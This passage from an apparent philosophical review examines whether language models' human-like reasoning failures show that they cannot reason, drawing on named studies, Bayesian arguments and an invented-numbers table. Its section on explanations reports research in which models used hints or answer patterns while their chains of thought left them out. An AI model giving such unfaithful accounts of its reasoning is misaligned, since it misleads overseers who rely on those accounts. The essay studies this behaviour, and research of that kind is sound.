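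Careful critics use the robustness argument only to lower our confidence that a model has an ability, so Step 4 also denies a claim they don't make. A wet pavement is evidence of rain, even though a neighbour may have washed his car. To answer these critics, a defender has to show that a model with the ability would fail this task nearly as often as a model without it.

### Moses and the surgeon

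Grzankowski and colleagues defend a cautious version of the argument. One of their examples is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Early or small language models often gave the same answer. The question is so similar to a familiar one that people and models give the familiar answer before checking the details. Grzankowski and colleagues use the same explanation for why models say that the surgeon in the altered riddle is the boy's mother, even when the riddle says that the mother died.

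They make a similar comparison for models that state plausible falsehoods as fact. In a well-known memory experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Later, many of them confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on the list. Association probably causes this mistake, but it doesn't follow that people can think only by association.

Grzankowski and colleagues call these comparisons suggestive and admit that people may be less vulnerable to the surgeon riddle than models are. The two cases also differ because a person has to remember who built the Ark to notice the mistake about Moses, while a model only has to use a sentence still in its prompt to detect the mistake about the surgeon. The closest human equivalent would be someone who has the altered riddle in front of her and still says that the surgeon is the mother.

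Some people would answer that the surgeon is the mother if they were skimming. If we then asked them who died in the crash, most would probably see their mistake at once. We can ask a model the same question. If it replies that the mother died and corrects its answer, the familiar riddle caused the mistake. If it replies that the mother died but still insists that she is the surgeon, we can no longer excuse its error by comparing it with the one people make about Moses.

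### The argument run backwards

Someone who accepts that people and models fail alike can also draw the opposite conclusion. If these failures show that models only match patterns, perhaps they show the same about people.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, come close to this view. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short descriptions of everyday events, each with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, a pan of soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. Nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but people often get this wrong. They do much better when they are told that the soup got colder and asked where it was.

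People got 71% of the questions right, when guessing would have given about 50%. People and models mostly did badly on the same kinds of question. The correlation across kinds of question was 0.89 for gemma-4-12b, the small model that matched people best. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human mistakes. When Studdiford and Lupyan gave a second group of 70 people another try at questions they had missed, many made the same mistake again, and some defended it.

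Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside the models. Some of a model's artificial neurons responded mainly to the particular things in a description, and others responded to its causal structure. Interfering with the first group reduced the model's resemblance to people more than interfering with the second. They conclude that everyday reasoning about causes relies heavily on pattern matching in both models and people.

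The evidence about people is much less direct, because nobody interfered with their neurons. Two systems can also make the same mistakes for different reasons. Two clocks can both be ten minutes slow, one because its battery is weak and the other because someone set it wrong. Some of the human answers may also be sensible. In ordinary conversation, people usually mention that Ali turned on the stove because it matters, so a reader may assume that the soup is being heated.

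The strongest models also matched people's answers less closely than some weaker models did. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human score. A defense of machine reasoning that relies on models being like us will therefore weaken as models improve.

Even if people match patterns, they may still be reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan don't regard pattern matching as shallow. A woman might say that the soup on the table will get colder because it is like every other hot meal she has left standing. She has reached that conclusion from facts that support it, so she is reasoning on the thin definition. To conclude that people don't reason because they match patterns, a sceptic has to assume that nobody can do both at once. We have good independent evidence that people reason, such as sound written arguments changing their answers to logic puzzles, so it is more sensible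 to give up the assumption. Critics of machines often rely on the same assumption, and they would have to give it up too.

### Why the same failure can count for more

Bayes' rule shows how people and models can fail in the same way and still warrant different conclusions about their abilities. In its simplest form, it multiplies the prior odds that a person or model has an ability by the chance of the failure if the ability is present, divided by the chance of the failure if the ability is absent.

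Suppose a woman fails an easy logic problem after all her friends have given the same wrong answer. Suppose also that the odds that she could solve such problems were 99 to 1 beforehand, and that under this pressure people with the ability fail 40% of the time and people without it fail 80% of the time. Her failure then halves the odds to 49.5 to 1, so the chance that she has the ability is still about 98%.

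The table compares her with three models. All the numbers are invented.

| Who failed, and when | Odds before | Chance of failing with the ability | Chance of failing without it | Chance of having the ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, after her friends gave a wrong answer | 99 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 98% |
| A model, after a change of names | 1 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 12.5% |
| A model with a better record, after a change of names | 9 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 56% |
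| A model, only when the user contradicts it | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% |

If a model gets a problem wrong after the names are changed, that is stronger evidence that it can't reason than if it gives way when someone contradicts it, because new names give a model that can reason little cause to fail. If it can work out how many apples Sophie has left, it should be able to do the same for Mohammed.

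But most of the difference between the woman and the models comes from the odds, before the failure, that each had the ability. If her failure had counted against her as heavily as the one after a change of names, with a ratio of one seventh, there would still be a 93% chance that she has the ability. The parity argument doesn't affect these starting odds. It only gives some reason to think that the ratio may be closer to one than critics believe.

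It is fair to start with high odds that people can reason, because we have watched them plan journeys, repair engines and explain their mistakes. A good record on new problems can also justify higher starting odds for a model, and its successes should count in the same way as its failures. With the invented numbers, a model that can reason succeeds 90% of the time when the names are changed, and one that can't succeeds 30% of the time. Each success therefore triples the odds that the model can reason, and two successes slightly outweigh one failure.

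Several failures can outweigh even very high initial odds that someone has an ability. If the woman failed seven times and each failure halved the odds, the chance that she had the ability would be only about 44%. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. If she failed seven times because the same friends were in the room, the later failures add little evidence to the first.

### Do models make our mistakes?

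A more direct reply to the parity argument is that models don't fail as people do. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this difference affects how we should interpret models' successes as well as their failures. A few exam questions can show whether a student understands something because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and the teacher will soon notice. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, it might pass the same exam without understanding them.

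GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it failed to produce a rhyme, and it afterwards identified the failure. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages with nothing behind their façades.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of it, and they misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples they saw. The paper gives the misclassification rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing.

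The study's weakness is that it doesn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues instead give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some are convincing, but people can't always apply a concept they can define. Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier research in which people who could say how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Plenty of people could also define iambic pentameter and then write a line that doesn't fit the meter.

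Van Duijn and colleagues give a better reply to "humans do it too", because they accept that humans do it and ask how much. They cite a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was likely, but only 13% of the time when it was unlikely. Expectations also affect how people read, which is why they miss typos in predictable sentences. But van Duijn and colleagues think this gap is larger than we should expect from anyone who really understood the task. Their case would be stronger with scores for people decoding the same messages. Newer reasoning models do much better, though they are still more successful with likely sentences.

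Other comparisons find a partial resemblance. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) used a formal theory of human reasoning to generate problems and predict the wrong conclusions people would draw from them. Models' mistakes overlapped with those predictions, and such mistakes correlated with a general score of model capability. This is hard to reconcile with Studdiford and Lupyan's finding that the most accurate models were less like people, though the tasks were very different. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), models and people made similar kinds of error, but order effects were weaker and less consistent in models.

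So neither a defender nor a critic can assume they know whether a model's mistake is like ours. Each kind of mistake needs its own comparison with people doing the same task.

### Measured against an ideal person

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, says that critics often judge machines against an idealised human who thinks calmly, knows her own motives and isn't swayed by her surroundings. He calls this mistake anthropofabulation, and researchers who study animals have made it too. In some comparisons of children with chimpanzees, the child sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzee faced a stranger from behind a plastic screen. When the child did better, researchers could easily overlook how much the lap had helped.

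Buckner objects, among other things, to how critics count examples when they complain that neural networks need millions, while a child can learn what a toy is from one. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a toy gives a baby 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, and her brain may replay them in her sleep. Buckner suggests counting this as tens of thousands of examples. That seems generous, since most of the views are nearly identical, but counting only one is certainly too low.

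He also answers the complaint that machines exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing what their designers wanted. People do this too. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* found they could earn points by repeatedly building and dismantling copper statues, and some kept at it for twelve hours. We conclude that the points were badly designed, not that these players can't understand what a game is for.

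Buckner leaves language out of his discussion, so we can't learn much about chatbots from his examples. But his charge applies to some research on language models. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, judged models partly against an imagined grade-school student. Real people scored 71% on Studdiford and Lupyan's questions, while an imaginary rational person would score close to 100%.

A comparison between people and models can be unequal even when it tests real people. The comparison of nested clauses mentioned earlier used sentences somewhat like "The dog that the cats that the man feeds chase barks", and only the people received any training. Millière and Rathkopf point out that once Lampinen gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as the people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

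The examples may have taught the models something new, rather than showing them what the task was. But the training could also have taught the people something new, so a critic who discounts Lampinen's result for this reason should discount the original human scores too.

Treating participants equally can involve giving them different tests. A blind student may need an exam in Braille, and it would be unfair to give her the printed one. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a test should put similar extra demands on each participant, and that we shouldn't mark a model down merely for using a different method. A model that adds numbers in an unfamiliar way can still add if its method works on new numbers.

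Millière and Rathkopf hold that research has to begin with human abilities but need not count every difference from them as a defect. This responds to a possible objection that human thought must be the standard because it is the only clear example of thought in language that we have.

Fair conditions can also count against models. If a model gets a hundred attempts and a program picks out the correct one, we should compare it with a person who gets a hundred attempts and the same program.

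### Did the models copy our mistakes?

Another difference is that models learned from text that people wrote. A photocopy of a student's exam contains all her mistakes, but the photocopier doesn't have her ability. A model's conformity or partisan bias might be copied from people in the same way, and so might its good answers.

This is a serious objection to a defender who points to shared mistakes as a sign of shared ability, but it is weaker as a general argument that models don't reason. Grzankowski and colleagues say that explaining what a model does by its training rules out explaining it by reasoning only if the two explanations compete. We can explain the councillor's vote by the activity of her neurons, but she may still have voted for a reason. Anyone who says that a model doesn't reason because it is "just doing matrix multiplication" has to explain how she could have reasons if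 her brain is "just firing neurons".

The claim that a model learned from text fits almost any answer the model could give, so it predicts very little. The hypothesis that a model can do a certain kind of logic is easier to prove wrong, because it predicts that the model will succeed on new problems of that kind, which we can test.

Sometimes training is clearly the better explanation. Suppose a model says it agreed with the other players because it felt embarrassed. Novels and interviews are full of people saying such things, so the model's training can explain the sentence without our supposing that the model felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this sort of argument about reports of conscious experience. A correct proof of a new theorem is harder to explain this way.

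People also learn their biases from other people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people act by completing patterns, somewhat as a language model does. On this view, a person implicitly asks what someone like her does in a situation like this, and answers from her memories and surroundings. She could therefore show these biases without a separate drive to protect her group.

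They apply this to the table about gun bans, imagining a supporter of gun control who first notices that crime fell in most cities with a ban. To check, he works out the proportions and finds that crime fell in a larger share of the cities without one. He decides that he must have misunderstood, then that the two groups of cities were probably different to begin with, and he returns to his first answer. Each step is a plausible continuation for someone with his politics. If people think like this, human partisans and models with a partisan persona are doing much the same thing, and it would be unfair to say that only the models are copying.

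The evidence from the gun table gives the theory little support. Leibo and colleagues wrote this train of thought themselves as an illustration, and the experiments recorded only people's final answers. The theory was also meant to explain why people who are good with numbers are more biased, but the best test so far found no such effect. Leibo and colleagues also claim that their theory can explain anything that reward-based theories can. If so, the finding that payment reduces partisan bias is not evidence for or against it.

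### Nothing to lose

A voter may avoid contradicting her friends for fear of losing them. A critic might say that a model's failures of reasoning can't be excused in the same way, because a model has no friends to lose.

But an interfering factor doesn't have to be a motive. Cold hands interfere with a pianist's playing without giving her any reason to play badly. Six wrong answers in a prompt can interfere with a model's processing even if nothing is at stake for it. The critic is right that we can't carry the explanation over from the human case. Someone who excuses a model's error has to identify what interfered, and "it wanted to fit in" isn't enough without independent evidence.

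If models lack our loyalties, we might also expect some social cues to affect them less. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compares how people and models rated comments, some of which contained a logical fallacy. In the control condition, people rated the faulty comments 1.47 points lower than the sound ones. This difference shrank to 0.42 points when a label attributed the comments to a human, but was 1.28 when the label named an AI. The order of the words also seemed to matter, as the difference was 0.49 points under the label "Human+AI" and 1.29 under "AI+Human".

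Three models were much steadier across the labels that mentioned a human. GPT-5.2 marked the faulty comments down by 0.65 to 0.72 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.22 to 1.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied a little more, from 0.59 to 0.78.

A model can be steady without being good at logic. Under these labels, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised fallacies only about half as much as people did in the control condition. The people could clearly detect the fallacies, but the label interfered. The two models may have been worse at detecting them, or may have used the rating scale more cautiously.

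### Whose mistake is it?

The councillor is the same person at a party meeting as at home with her accounts. It is less obvious what to compare her with in the case of machines, because the same model can play a conservative voter in one conversation and a liberal in the next, and it can also be one part of a larger system.

Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a system may have an ability that the language model alone lacks. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. Van Duijn and colleagues compare such additions to a philosophical example in which a man with a poor memory always consults his notebook, so the notebook is arguably part of the system that remembers.

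We therefore need to identify what failed before we decide what the failure shows. In the medical teams described earlier, one agent sometimes read a scan correctly and was then overruled. The team's mistake is no more evidence against that agent's ability than a council's bad decision is against a member who opposed it. If a model misreads a table only when it is given a partisan persona, the failure is good evidence about how it behaves with that persona, but weaker evidence about what it can do without one.

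People play parts too. The councillor may defend her party's figures in public and admit in private that they are wrong. But she has a view of her own while she plays the part, and it is unclear whether a model does. The helpful assistant that answers when nobody has assigned a persona is also a product of training, so we shouldn't assume that it is the real model. We can still say in which set-up the model reads the table correctly, and that is usually all we need to know about the ability.

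### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model's chain of thought can leave out what produced the answer, so reading it doesn't settle whether the model reasoned. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and their explanations justified those choices without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models by adding hints to questions. The models often used a hint without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

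This is much like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Buckner describes an even stranger human case. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connection between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters can then show an instruction such as "walk" to the right half only, and the patient gets up. When asked why, he answers with the left half, which handles most language but didn't receive the instruction, and he may say he wanted to get a Coke.

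Buckner thinks we confuse the cause of a decision with a justification for it. People also seem to prefer a good justification to an accurate account of the cause. In one experiment he describes, a program played the video game *Frogger* and gave reasons for its moves. People were happier with reasons modelled on what human players had said than with more accurate ones. If people have the same preference when they rate a language model's answers, training on their ratings may encourage explanations that sound good but leave out what caused the answer.

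The shoppers gave their reasons after choosing, but a model writes its chain of thought before its final answer, so the text can help produce that answer. It clearly helped GPT-5.4, which was far more accurate on questions about lines of people when it could write a long chain of thought. On an easier question, the same kind of text may contribute nothing.

An experimenter can test whether a model's chain of thought produces its answer by changing or deleting part of the text. If no change to the text alters the answer, the text wasn't producing it. Psychologists can run only a roughly similar test on people. Leibo and colleagues cite a study in which people made moral judgements while doing another demanding task. The distraction removed signs of rationalising but left the judgements unchanged, which suggests that the rationalising hadn't produced them.

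An incomplete explanation doesn't show that a model failed to reason, any more than it did for the doctor who recited the textbook. But if a sensible chain of thought can accompany an answer that came from a hint, the chain of thought alone doesn't show that the model reasoned. We have to change the facts in the problem and see whether the answer changes as it should, which is also the best way to test whether people reason.

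### Relying on a system and ruling out a danger

The reason for a failure matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a hospital wants a model to check prescriptions, and the model abandons correct answers when a doctor contradicts it. The hospital needs to know how often this happens. It makes little difference to a patient whether the model lacked the knowledge or had it and gave way.

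The parity argument doesn't help the hospital either. Pharmacists also make mistakes, so the hospital should compare the two error rates. If pharmacists miss one dangerous prescription in a thousand and the model misses one in a hundred, the hospital shouldn't be reassured that both make mistakes. It should also check whether they miss the same prescriptions, because a pharmacist can catch a model's mistake only if she doesn't make it too.

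To show that a model can't break into a computer network, a developer needs evidence that it lacks the competence to do so. Poor performance in one set-up is weak evidence of that. The model may have failed because it had the wrong tools, too little time, or a prompt that led it to refuse, and someone else may later remove the obstacle.

Even many failed attempts may not show that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds once in every hundred tries has about a 61% chance of failing 50 times in a row (0.99⁵⁰). That success rate makes it useless for checking prescriptions, but it could be very useful to an attacker, who is almost certain to succeed at least once in a thousand tries.

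The last model in the table of invented numbers shows how one result can affect the two decisions differently. The model failed when a user contradicted it, which left a 38% chance that it had the ability. Averaging over both possibilities gives about a 68% chance that it will fail again the next time someone contradicts it (0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.8), which is too high for anyone to rely on it in that situation. But if the ability were dangerous, a 38% chance that the model had it would be far too high to rule the ability out.
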